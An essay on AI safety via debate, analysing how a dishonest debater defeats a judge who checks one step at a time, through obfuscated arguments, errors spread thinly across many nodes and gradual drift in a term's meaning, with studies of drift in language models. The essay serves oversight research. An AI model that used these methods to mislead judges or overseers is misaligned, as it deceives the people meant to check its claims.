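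The dishonest debater can also complain that the proof of the honest debater's test contains an error somewhere, and that he can't find it because the proof is so long. The judge then hears the same complaint from both sides. Any step she checks will be right in the honest proof and almost certainly right in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, because a judge could see that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than finding the factors. The case is less clear for physics. They drew part of the tree for honest answers to two physics questions, and each had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was over whether something was practically certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, a requirement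 they call probably unreasonable.

Barnes had run into the problem earlier, while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that without friction it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) that one pipe had the higher pressure and so squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the flaw. She could still have offered the perpetual motion argument, but then the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

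There is little evidence that dishonest debaters can do this at will. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of the arguments, looked them over and judged that people would get good at it with practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have since designed rules under which the dishonest debater no longer gains when neither side can find a flaw.

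### A false total in small shares

The counting example of Barnes and colleagues also starts from a conclusion that both debaters know is false. Suppose 6,400 numbers in a long range have a certain property. Alice, who is dishonest, claims there are 6,464. She and Bob both know the true total, but they can only estimate the count for most smaller parts of the range.

Alice begins with her best estimates for the two halves, say 3,190 and 3,216. They add up to 6,406, which is 58 short of her claim, so she adds 29 to each and claims 3,219 and 3,245. In general, if her false total is *T* and her estimates are *a* and *b*, she claims

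*a* + ½(*T* − *a* − *b*) and *b* + ½(*T* − *a* − *b*)

These always add up to *T*, so Bob can't object to the arithmetic. Each half is 32 too high on average. Whichever half Bob challenges, Alice divides it again in the same way, and the average excess in each part falls to 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

After six halvings there are 64 intervals. If each actually contains 100 of the numbers, Alice claims it contains about 101. Suppose the best possible estimate is accurate only to within 3. An estimate of 100 is then consistent with any count from 97 to 103, including Alice's, so Bob can't refute any of her 64 claims even though all of them are false.

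He would have a better chance if he could look at all the intervals together. If his estimates are typically off by about 3, in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the error in the sum grows only with the square root of the number of estimates. The sum is then typically off by only 24, so he could notice an excess of 64. (If his estimates all err in the same direction, the sum could be off by as much as 192 and he would learn nothing.) But with recursion he ends up judging a single interval, where the excess of 1 is smaller than his typical error.

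This outcome depends on having no exact count at the bottom. If the 64 small intervals could be counted exactly, Bob would win wherever he looked. Barnes and colleagues assume that debaters can count small intervals exactly, so in their version Alice needs far more intervals than she has errors. Because counts are whole numbers, an excess of 64 amounts to roughly 64 errors of 1. After sixteen halvings there are 65,536 intervals, and nearly all of Alice's claims about them are correct. Each time Bob picks a half at random, he loses about half of the errors still within reach. Six choices reduce the 64 errors to about one, and after ten more he has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending on an error.

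The counting example therefore becomes an obfuscated argument if the counts at the bottom are exact, because it then has a few definite errors in unknown places. If those counts are only estimates, there are errors everywhere, each too small to prove.

### Where meaning drift belongs

None of these sources discusses meaning drift by name, so how it relates to these faults is inferred from them. Drift seems to involve the senses of a term, as the iceberg debate does, and to spread the shift in meaning across the argument, as Alice spreads her excess when nobody can count exactly.

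The bank's first and last senses of "reviewed" differ as much as "the ice" and "the ice and the air", but no single node contains both. If the honest debater asks at one node whether "reviewed" means "read within a week" or "read within a day", the bank can give a straight answer. That answer does the bank little harm as long as the judge thinks the two meanings are close enough. The bank can also fix the sense at every node in advance, whereas the dishonest debater in the iceberg case has to wait for the challenge before choosing one.

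A strict judge could refuse to let any term change between neighbouring nodes. This would stop the bank, but also many honest debaters, since they too rephrase their claims and can't explain every phrase exactly in a small space. The bank can use any allowance she makes for them. This allowance plays the same role as the margin of 3 in the counting example.

The boundary between drift and ambiguity is probably not sharp. Drift could be described as ambiguity with seven meanings instead of two, and Barnes and colleagues did worry about phrases with many meanings. The clear cases differ in whether settling the meaning at the disputed node helps. Once the dishonest debater has said which iceberg he means, the honest debater knows which of his claims to attack and should win there. But if the bank says at one node that it means "read within a day", the other five shifts remain. The honest debater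 would have to hold the bank to that meaning throughout the argument, which requires comparing distant nodes.

Obfuscated arguments depend on what the debaters don't know. If somebody published the factors of RSA-2048, the honest debater could pick the right half every time. No similar discovery would help the honest debater in the bank's case. Both sides may already know that the log exists, that hardly anyone reads it, and how "reviewed" has changed its meaning six times. The honest debater can understand the whole argument and still lose if the rules require identifying one bad node and the judge accepts small shifts.

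Epistemicists would instead say that the bank's argument contains one definite false step in an unknown place, so it fits the description of an obfuscated argument quite well. Even so, more computing power could in principle reveal the factors of RSA-2048, but it would not reveal where ordinary usage draws the line for "reviewed".

The comparison with counting is imperfect too. Bob could add up 64 estimates and compare the result with Alice's total, but a judge can't add the shift "from a day to an hour" to the shift "from reading to approving", because shifts of meaning have no common unit. Drift is easier to expose in another way, since comparing the two ends of the bank's argument is enough, whereas Bob gains nothing by comparing the first interval with the last. The more recent debate rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) let an opponent object that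 an argument is too sensitive to small errors in its subclaims. This objection is relevant to faults spread over many nodes, but the rules still treat each subclaim as true or false, and the bank can make "our payments are reviewed" true at any node by choosing a suitable sense.

| Fault | Where it lies | Who knows of it | Does pointing at one node win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double meaning | Between two uses of one term | The dishonest debater, and usually the honest one; the judge may miss it | Only after the dishonest debater has committed to one sense |
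| Obfuscated argument | In a few false steps among very many | Both debaters know that there is a flaw, but neither knows where | Yes, but nobody knows which node to point at |
| False total in small shares, with only estimates at the bottom | In every part, a little at a time | Both debaters know that the total is false | No, because each excess is smaller than the margin of error |
| Meaning drift | Between the first sense and the last, across many small shifts | Both debaters may know all of it | No, if the judge accepts each small shift when she sees it alone |

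## Why does a judge who sees one step at a time miss it?

When a judge approves a node by itself, she has found a reading of its words on which the node holds up. If she approves all seven of the bank's nodes this way, she has found a reading for each, but the readings may differ. The conclusion follows only if a single reading works at every node.

### One reading for each node, or one for all

The mistake is a swap of two quantifiers, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Write *n* for a node and *r* for a reading of the term. Local checking shows that

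∀*n* ∃*r*: node *n* is good on reading *r*

whereas a sound argument needs

∃*r* ∀*n*: node *n* is good on reading *r*

If one reading suits every node, then each node has a reading that suits it, but the reverse doesn't follow. Each member of a committee may be free on some day this week even though there is no day when all of them are free.

Suppose the judge accepts each of the bank's nodes when "reviewed" has the sense the bank gives it there, or a neighbouring sense. The judge then accepts node 1 under senses 1 and 2, node 2 under senses 1 to 3, node 3 under senses 2 to 4, and so on up to node 7, under senses 6 and 7. Each node is acceptable under some sense, but no single sense works for all seven, because nodes 1 and 4 have none in common.

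Checking a few neighbouring nodes together doesn't help much, because any three in a row share the sense of the middle one. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. That judge would accept every part of the bank's argument. A judge who could follow four would catch it, but the bank could then take smaller steps. If it divided each of its six shifts into ten, the judge's allowance would cover ten of the new steps in either direction, and any 21 nodes in a row would share the sense of the middle one.

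In the bank example, the senses get stricter from one node to the next, so comparing the first and last nodes is enough to expose the drift. Drift can be harder to detect when a word's meaning varies in several ways at once. If Ann is free on Monday and Tuesday, Bob on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Carl on Monday and Wednesday, then any two can meet, but no day works for all three. Similarly, every pair of nodes might share a reading of a word like "good" even though no single reading fits the whole argument.

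The same gap appears in text written by language models. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley, written by Llama-2-13b-chat, that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into separate facts and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. This biography scores 100% because each fact is true of some Dick Hanley.

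Chiang and Lee's measure groups the facts that an ordinary reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the real person who fits the group best and checks every fact in it against that person's page, so pages about different people can't each confirm some of the facts. Under this measure, the score of a paragraph about "John Hemming" that mixed up three people fell from 100% to 71%. Across the biographies that human annotators scored, the new measure gave 8% to 16% lower scores to two models that often mixed people up.

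These models are from 2023, and the error comes from a name shared by a swimmer and a football man, which is a double meaning rather than gradual drift. The remedy also relies on Wikipedia's list of people who share a name, and no such list exists for the senses of "reviewed". But the case shows that a text can pass every local check without anyone having tried to deceive. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) produced such texts deliberately, using a language model to turn summaries of books and television episodes into false stories made of correct individual claims.

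### A state too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues give a mathematical example of the gap. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed rule from each state to the next, runs for 2ⁿ steps. Its state includes everything in its memory and is too long to write out within the debate. The machine starts in state A, and the dishonest debater falsely claims that it ends in state C. As with the count of primes, he must also say what happens halfway, at state B, so that the honest debater can dispute one half of the run.

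Checking one step at a time would work if the judge could read B in full. The machine doesn't get from A to C, so there must be a wrong step either between A and B or between B and C. But the dishonest debater can offer only a short description of B, which fits many precise states.

In the first round, the honest debater can still tell which half to dispute. Barnes and colleagues reason that exactly one precise state follows from A and exactly one leads to C, and that these two states differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1), so he can decide by asking for the value of that bit.

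After another round or so, both ends of the disputed stretch, X and Z, are midpoints from earlier rounds. Like the new midpoint, Y, they are now only descriptions. A huge number of readings of Y may fit some reading of X, and a huge number may fit some reading of Z, without any reading of Y fitting both.

For a simpler example, suppose the machine is a counter that adds 10 in each half of the stretch. The dishonest debater describes X as "between 20 and 24", Y as "in the thirties" and Z as "between 45 and 49". A judge who sees only the first half finds nothing wrong, because X could be 22 and Y could be 32. The second half also looks fine on its own, because Y could be 37 and Z could be 47. But no single value of Y works for both halves, since the first requires Y to be at most 34 and the second requires it to be at least 35.

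In the toy example, the honest debater could ask whether Y is below 35. The real machine leaves too much open for such questions to settle. If the description of Y leaves 1,000 bits unsettled and each question settles one, 950 remain after fifty questions. The dishonest debater can choose his answers so that some of the remaining readings make one half wrong and others make the other half wrong. Barnes and colleagues conclude that no feasible number of questions will show which half is wrong.

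The bank example requires the judge to tolerate a small mismatch at each node. But in the machine example, even a judge who insisted on exact agreement within each half would approve both halves, because the descriptions are shorter than the things they describe.

### How a debater can use the gap

Suppose the judge sees only the sentence "Staff read each payment within a day, so our payments are reviewed." That is fine as ordinary English. But the bank's conclusion requires somebody to approve the payment within ten minutes, and the judge sees no mention of this.

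The judge will probably also be charitable. When a sentence has several possible meanings, people tend to pick one that makes it reasonable, and conversation would be hard if they didn't. But a judge who is charitable at each node separately chooses a reading after seeing that node, so the reading can change from node to node. Local checking has the same order of quantifiers, since it requires every node to have some acceptable reading but doesn't require one reading to work for all of them.

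Recursion then keeps the mismatched uses apart, but not completely. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge also receives the earlier rounds and may use them to understand what the words in the last round mean, but she has to decide who won the last round. When the debaters divide an argument into halves, the first round does bring distant nodes together. The bank's first round would contain nodes 1, 4 and 7. If all three say only "our payments are reviewed", the judge has nothing to notice. If the bank has to spell out the senses, she may well see the jump from a log to a person's approval, but she doesn't have to rule on it yet. By the time she does, the debaters have narrowed the six shifts to three, then to one or two, and finally to a single small one.

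Some of the other rules also help the bank. Each debater may raise several objections, but they have to fit into 250 characters, too few to describe sixty shifts. When several objections are in dispute, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which one the next round is about. They did this to make the test harder, and it would let the bank pick its smallest shift. The judge may also assume that anything both debaters accept is true, so if the honest debater lets a shift pass because it is too small to fight over, the judge counts it as settled.

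Barnes and colleagues saw something similar in their physics debates. Dishonest debaters often broke a question down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking such a breakdown than when they made their own argument.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues gives some idea of how much a liar gains by not having to keep to one story. Two programs, one honest and one lying, see a picture of a handwritten digit. A third program, the judge, sees only the few pixels they choose to reveal. In one version, the liar names a false digit at the start and must persuade the judge of it. In the other, the liar wins if the judge ends up with any wrong digit, even if which one depends on the honest program's moves.

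| Pixels revealed | Honest player wins if the liar may change the lie | Honest player wins if the liar must commit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, the liar's success rate falls from about 40% to 15% when one lie has to work against every line of play. The game involved no words, and changing a 4 into a 9 is hardly a gradual shift. But the two versions of the game differ only in the swap of quantifiers, so the swap mattered a good deal.

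### Sixty nodes in numbers

Suppose an argument has sixty nodes and one contains a gross flaw that the judge would recognise on sight. If she checks six nodes at random, she has a 10% chance of finding it. If she checks all sixty, she will find it.

Suppose an argument of sixty nodes has no gross flaw, but the meaning of a term shifts by 1 unit in the same direction from each node to the next, and the judge notices only shifts of at least 5 units. (Shifts of meaning have no natural unit, so this is only a model.) The judge will find nothing by checking six nodes one at a time, or even all sixty, because each step changes the meaning by only 1 unit. Comparing the first and last nodes would reveal the drift, because they are 59 units apart.

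She doesn't need to choose the two end nodes. Sixty nodes make 1,770 pairs, and 1,540 of them are at least five places apart, so a pair picked at random would reveal the drift 87% of the time.

| What the judge does | Chance of finding one gross flaw | Chance of finding the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Checks six random nodes singly | 10% | 0% |
| Checks all sixty singly | 100% | 0% |
| Compares two random nodes | 3% | 87% |
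| Compares the first node with the last | 3% | 100% |

Comparing two nodes out of sixty is a poor way to look for an ordinary mistake, since it leaves the rest unchecked. A judge who worries about both ordinary mistakes and meaning drift has to check each step and also compare nodes that are far apart.

The sharp threshold of 5 units is unrealistic, as people sometimes notice very small changes. So suppose instead that the judge has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious at any node. Over sixty independent checks, the chance that she raises at least one alarm is

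1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

An honest argument may also change its wording a little at each node, harmlessly. If those changes look the same to the judge as drift, she has the same 70% chance of raising an alarm over sixty nodes, so an alarm doesn't help her tell which kind of argument she is reading. Even if drift made her slightly more suspicious, raising her chance of an alarm from 2% to 3% a node, she would raise one in 84% of drifting arguments. If she had thought the two kinds of argument equally likely, an alarm would make her only about 54% sure that this one was drifting. And in a debate that ends with a ruling on one node, she gets one check rather than sixty.

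Whether variation in wording is harmless depends on how the wording varies. If an honest debater's phrases all stay within 1 unit of one fixed sense, no two of them are more than 2 units apart, and comparing the first and last uses never causes a false alarm. But if he rephrases each node from the one before and strays by 1 unit in a random direction each time, the first and last uses differ by 5 units or more about 60% of the time. In those cases the term's meaning has moved, though nobody intended it, and a conclusion that needs the original sense may not follow, so not all of them are false alarms.

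Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem in debates about random processes, such as a simulation of the weather. A dishonest debater who reports such a simulation can choose the random element at each step so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Sixty heads in a row, for example, have a probability of about one in a billion billion, but a judge who looks at one toss sees only an ordinary result. Irving and colleagues suggest that the honest debater could sometimes point to a quantity that keeps moving one way when chance fluctuations ought to cancel out, but they doubt that such a quantity always exists. In meaning drift, it may often exist. All six of the bank's shifts make "reviewed" stricter, whereas innocent rephrasing would presumably have loosened it now and then.

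### Why the theory looked more promising

The hope that a judge could settle a large question by ruling on one small claim rests partly on a theorem. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. They then asked which questions a debate before this judge could settle if both debaters played perfectly.

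The judge can settle more kinds of questions as the number of statements in the debate grows. With no statements, she can settle only questions that she can answer by herself. With one statement from one debater, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check (the class NP). If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether a player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. An amateur judge can check that each move was legal and count the score at the end, even though she can't tell whether a move was good.

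The proof uses the fact that one can write any such question as a formula of the form

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge. Alice chooses *x*₀, *x*₂ and so on to make *H* say yes, and Bob chooses *x*₁, *x*₃ and so on to make *H* say no. Once Alice has chosen *x*₀, it has the same value wherever it appears, and *H* is the same program throughout. So the theorem implicitly assumes that statements keep their meaning.

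It also assumes that the statements have polynomial size. The Turing machine example violates this condition, since nobody can write down the machine's state. Barnes and colleagues point out that debate in this form can't go beyond PSPACE, and they expect the limit to show up in practice as harmful ambiguity. The bank's argument easily meets the size condition, but it goes wrong because the judge gives the same words, "our payments are reviewed", seven different values.

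Later theoretical work still makes this assumption. Li and colleagues (October 2026) represent human judgment as a fixed function that takes the text of a question and returns yes or no, and they say that all earlier theoretical work on debate did the same. They also require that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct answer to the main claim. In this model, if every claim at the bottom of an argument tree is true and every combination is legitimate, the claim at the top must be true. But a charitable judge of the bank's argument approves every claim at the bottom and every combination, and the claim at the top is still false. The model rules this out, much as classical logic rules out the non-transitive consequence that some philosophers use to explain the heap.

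One could try to restore the assumption by writing each sense out in full. The step would then read "staff read it within a week, so staff read it within a day", which is plainly invalid, and a judge who behaved like *H* would reject it. But a person may still accept it as near enough. The words have kept their meaning, so her error comes from judging whether the step is close to true instead of whether it is true.

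Li and colleagues think one should be very suspicious of arguments like the bank's, which need every subclaim to be true and depend on fuzzy human judgment about each one. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the claim is false but a debater says that two thirds of the papers support it, many of those papers must not support it, and an opponent who checks one of them at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater says that exactly 50 do, as few as one of those may be bad, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. An argument that needs every subclaim is just as fragile, because one error anywhere can ruin it.

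That is good advice, but their guarantee would not catch the bank example. A chain of 64 shifts can be halved in six rounds, with only two subclaims in each round, so no single round looks very sensitive. The guarantee is then that the opponent reaches a false claim in at least one debate out of 64 on average, which could be enough over several hundred debates. But the opponent wins only if the judge recognises that the claim is false.

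### Arguments that one can check in pieces

Local checking works very well in some fields. Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would succeed in formal mathematics, so they chose physics puzzles that needed little of it. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it to a single inference: free functors are the left adjoints of forgetful functors, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A reader who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows.

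She can do so because definitions fix the terms for the whole proof. A "left adjoint" on page 1,729 means exactly what it meant on page 12, and exact sameness carries over along a chain of any length. Formal logic is stricter still, counting a step as valid only if it would preserve truth on every reading of its non-logical terms. If each step is valid on every reading, then all the steps are valid on any single reading, and the order of the quantifiers no longer matters. The bank's steps would fail this test, but so would most honest arguments in ordinary language, because they depend on what the words mean.

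Irving and colleagues were uneasy about their own example and questioned whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand. A judge who relies only on the pattern of the words cannot notice when a word changes meaning. In mathematics, definitions prevent such changes. In the bank's argument, this judge would see "our payments are reviewed, so our payments are reviewed" and approve it.

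Computer scientists have found another way to make local checking reliable. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen symbols. As *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* defines it, if the claim is true, there is a proof that always passes. If the claim is false, every supposed proof passes with a probability of at most 1/2, so ten independent tests would let a false proof through less than once in a thousand attempts. The PCP theorem establishes that every claim in NP has a proof of this kind, and that the number of symbols to read stays the same however long the proof is. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explains that the choice has to be random because the rest of the proof would be irrelevant if the verifier always read the same few symbols.

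This is possible because the prover has to write the proof in a special code. *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* compares it to an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can tell when noise has damaged it. Here the damage comes from a cheat trying to hide a mistake. An ordinary sixty-line proof may contain only one wrong line, and a reader who checks six lines at random will miss it nine times out of ten. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) explains that in the coded version, a false claim has to violate a fixed fraction of all possible checks. If that fraction were one half, six random checks would miss the fraud only once in 64 times.

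Drift also spreads a fault over the whole argument, but with nearly the opposite effect, because the fault is spread so thinly that it fails no check. Nobody has shown how to put an argument in ordinary English into a code that would prevent this. Each symbol in these codes is either right or wrong, whereas the sense in which an argument uses "reviewed" can be slightly off. Exactness seems to matter even in mathematics. The 2026 paper extends the subject to problems about real numbers, which can also differ by tiny amounts, and notes that little seems to be known about locally testable codes over the real numbers.

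### The case for small pieces

Showing the judge the whole argument at once is not a practical fix, because the full argument tree is usually too large to show to anyone. If every claim had 99 subclaims, as in the example of the published papers, three levels would produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. Comparing every pair of them would take more than 470 billion comparisons.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about an earlier set of debate rules that avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion. They call this a "significant sacrifice", because recursion lets the debaters focus on a small part of an argument that is far too long to read in full. In a dispute about a large computer program, for example, recursion means the judge has to understand only one claim about one piece of the code.

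Experience with less structured debates supports judging one step at a time. Before Barnes and colleagues introduced recursion, judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered, and debaters often restated their most persuasive points instead of narrowing down the disagreement. A judge who receives all sixty nodes at once may not be much better at noticing drift. By the time she reaches node 60, she may not remember what the word meant in node 3, and she may not go back to compare the two uses.

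This objection is much stronger against showing the judge everything than against showing her two well-chosen nodes. Comparing the first and last uses of one term takes about as much attention as checking one ordinary step, and asking about the same test case in both places might take even less. But somebody has to choose the term and the nodes. The honest debater may know which ones to pick, but a dishonest opponent can ask for comparisons too. If the honest argument has sixty nodes, he could search all 1,770 pairs for the two phrases that look most different out of context, then accuse the honest debater of changing the subject.

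## Do people and language models drift, and do they notice?

The judge who misses every shift smaller than 5 units and the judge who has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious at each node are both hypothetical. Experiments give a rough idea of how real people and language models behave. Some track how much a text changes over many small steps, and others test whether a reader notices a change. This evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments had a debater gradually shift the meaning of a term while a judge ruled on single nodes.

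### Texts that pass through many hands

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last version often has little to do with the first. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran a similar test on language models. They had a model translate 450 English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times, each time starting from the previous result.

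In one news item, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation through Thai, the slabs had become a single slab. After ten, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After fifty, the bus received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and after a hundred, the compensation went to a small car.

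A fine has turned into something close to its opposite, much as "reviewed" does in the bank example. But these snapshots don't show whether the fine became compensation in one bad translation or over several slightly bad ones. Most of the changes also concern facts (a lorry, a bus, a car) rather than the meaning of a term.

Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore to measure each version's accuracy against the original text. On news articles, one model lost accuracy about four and a half times as fast when translating through Thai as through French, and the other more than five times as fast. Both models were small, so larger ones may do better. Tighter instructions and less randomness in the output slowed the loss but did not stop it.

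Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, asked where such chains end up. They gave six models 20 starting texts and ran five chains of 50 steps from each. Depending on the chain, the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At every step the researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

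They then fitted a straight line to each property:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain pulls every text towards the same value, *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − *s*. As an invented example, suppose difficulty is measured in years of schooling, *I* is 9.6 and *s* is 0.2. The attractor is then 12. A text that starts at 20 moves to 13.6 after one chain and 12.3 after two, while a text that starts at 8 moves to 11.2 and then 11.8. By then the difficulty of both texts has nearly stopped changing, and the gap between them has shrunk from 12 years to about half a year.

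The fitted lines had an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity fell to almost zero within a few steps. The pull was weakest when the models had to keep the meaning and strongest when they were free to continue the text. Difficulty best shows the problem with checking one step at a time, because a single pass through a model preserved it but a whole chain changed it dramatically. However, the four properties don't include the meanings of words, which can change while a text's length and tone stay the same.

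People's chains converge too. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* describes a web-based game of telephone in which people passed along spoken sentences, producing 2,999 recordings. The sentences moved towards what speakers of the language would expect to hear. The researchers sorted the chains into four groups by how likely the starting sentence was. Under nearly every language model they used as a measure, the variance between the groups fell to less than a quarter of its initial value, which means the differences shrank to less than about half. The sentences were still becoming more predictable when the game ended.

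These experiments may make drift look milder than it would be in an argument, because many of them tell the players to be faithful. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes this objection to an earlier telephone game in which models had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Its own version also tests a plain request to relay the message and a request to relay it as inaccurately as possible, with 100 chains of 15 models for each instruction. A dishonest debater is more like a model given the last instruction, except that he wants the message to be wrong in one particular way.

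### A pull towards stronger claims

Accidental drift can have a direction, so we can't assume that its errors partly cancel. The attractors are already evidence of this, and a study of how models convey opinions gives a clearer example. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that stance. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the instruction, then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed.

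They did this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions, with nine models. With the standard prompts, the best model, GPT-4.1, preserved 69% of the stances and GPT-5.4 preserved 59%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

All nine models turned moderate stances into extreme ones more often than the reverse. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4 turned about 82% of its moderate stances into the extreme stance on the same side, but only about 0.5% of its extreme stances into moderate ones. "Agree" remained "agree" 15% of the time, compared with 99.6% for "agree strongly".

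This covers only one step of writing and one of reading. If further rounds worked the same way, "agree" would have about a 2% chance of staying unchanged through two rounds, while "agree strongly" would have a 96% chance of staying unchanged through ten. Most opinions would soon reach an extreme and stay there. The drift would then seem to have stopped if each round were compared only with the one before.

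Liu and colleagues tried several remedies. Changing the order of the options, adding worked examples and telling the model to check its answer made little difference. GPT-5.4's score rose to 78% when it had more room to reason and had to review its answer as an impartial third party would, but it then preserved neutral stances less often, and strengthening remained its most common error.

The bank's argument also moves from a weak claim to a strong one. A model that tends to overstate what it has read could contribute to such a shift even without deception, although strengthening an opinion about fuel tax differs from giving "reviewed" a stricter meaning.

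### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Drift No More?*. In one of their tasks, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The user made requests that worked against these rules, first asking for a slightly more conversational text, then for a personal anecdote, and so on. In another task, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight.

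At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next word with GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero if the two models' probabilities match exactly and grows as they differ more. The divergence fluctuated around a fairly steady level. If drift had accumulated, the divergence should have risen from turn to turn.

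To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ

*D*ₜ is the gap at turn *t*. If *b* is negative, the gap tends to shrink when it is above the balance point, −*a*/*b*, and grow when it is below. For the smaller Llama model in the rewriting task, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the balance point was 20.4.

Reminding the models of their goal usually helped. With the simulated customers, reminders reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%, and another model that judged the replies scored them 16% to 27% higher. In the rewriting task, reminders brought the smaller Llama closer to the reference, lowering its level from 20.4 to 17.6, but the larger one moved further away, from 14.8 to 15.7.

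This is limited evidence about meaning drift, because the measure compares the model with another model that reads the same conversation. If both models come to use a word in the same new sense, the gap between them stays the same and the measure doesn't detect the change. The original goal is fixed, but nobody measured whether any particular word still meant at turn eight what it meant at turn one.

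In the rewriting task, the fitted slope *b* was close to −1 for both the larger Llama and GPT-4.1. Gaps that varied randomly around a fixed average, independently from turn to turn, would produce such a slope. This explanation is plausible because the passage and the rules stay in the conversation, so the model can go back to them at every turn, unlike a player in a game of telephone, who has only the latest version.

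A small model shows how much this matters. Let *x* be a term's distance from its original sense. At each step, the term keeps a fraction λ of that distance and moves by one more unit:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = λ*x*ₜ ± 1

An accidental shift may go either way, whereas a debater can choose the same sign every time. After sixty steps, the typical distance is:

| What happens to the distance already covered | Random direction | Always the same direction |
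|---|---|---|
| All of it remains (λ = 1) | about 8 | 60 |
| Half of it disappears at each step (λ = ½) | about 1 | 2 |

Drift levels off in the bottom row, even for a debater who always pushes the same way, but it never does in the top row. The debater in the bottom row still keeps the term 2 units from where it began, which might be enough for his purposes. The results of Dongre and colleagues suggest that a model with the original instructions in its context resembles the bottom row. A debate with local checking is more likely to resemble the top row, because a judge who compares each sense only with the previous one does nothing to pull the term back.

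A dishonest debater chooses which term to shift, in which direction, and how far, based on what he needs to reach his conclusion. Careless models overstate whatever they are given, and they overstate opinions quite consistently, so drift in a consistent direction is also not enough to tell the two apart.

### Discussions that lose the problem

Researchers who study groups of models discussing a problem together also use the word "drift". In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of a model different expert roles and had them discuss tasks for seven turns. The models cooperated, so there was no honest or dishonest side. The researchers scored the group's joint answer after every turn. If a later answer scored worse than an earlier one, they called this "problem drift".

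Drift occurred at some point in 7% of discussions of questions that need several steps of reasoning, and in 89% of discussions of a paraphrasing task. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because a multiple-choice answer has to switch from right to wrong before its score falls, whereas a slight rewording can lower the score of a paraphrase. Still, Becker and colleagues observed many small wording changes whose effects added up. After a translation got worse, the group restored its earlier quality in only 9% of cases, compared with 45% for questions about ethics.

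The models reached a first agreement within two turns in 99% of discussions. After that they had little left to settle but had to keep talking. They repeated each other, criticised things that were fine and made changes for the sake of it. The answers got worse although nobody needed them to, so this seems a different process from the bank's. But it shows that a group can move away from a good answer by agreeing to each change in turn.

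### Do people notice?

People can start to apply a word differently when the examples in front of them change. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical requests. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to resist it, did not remove it.

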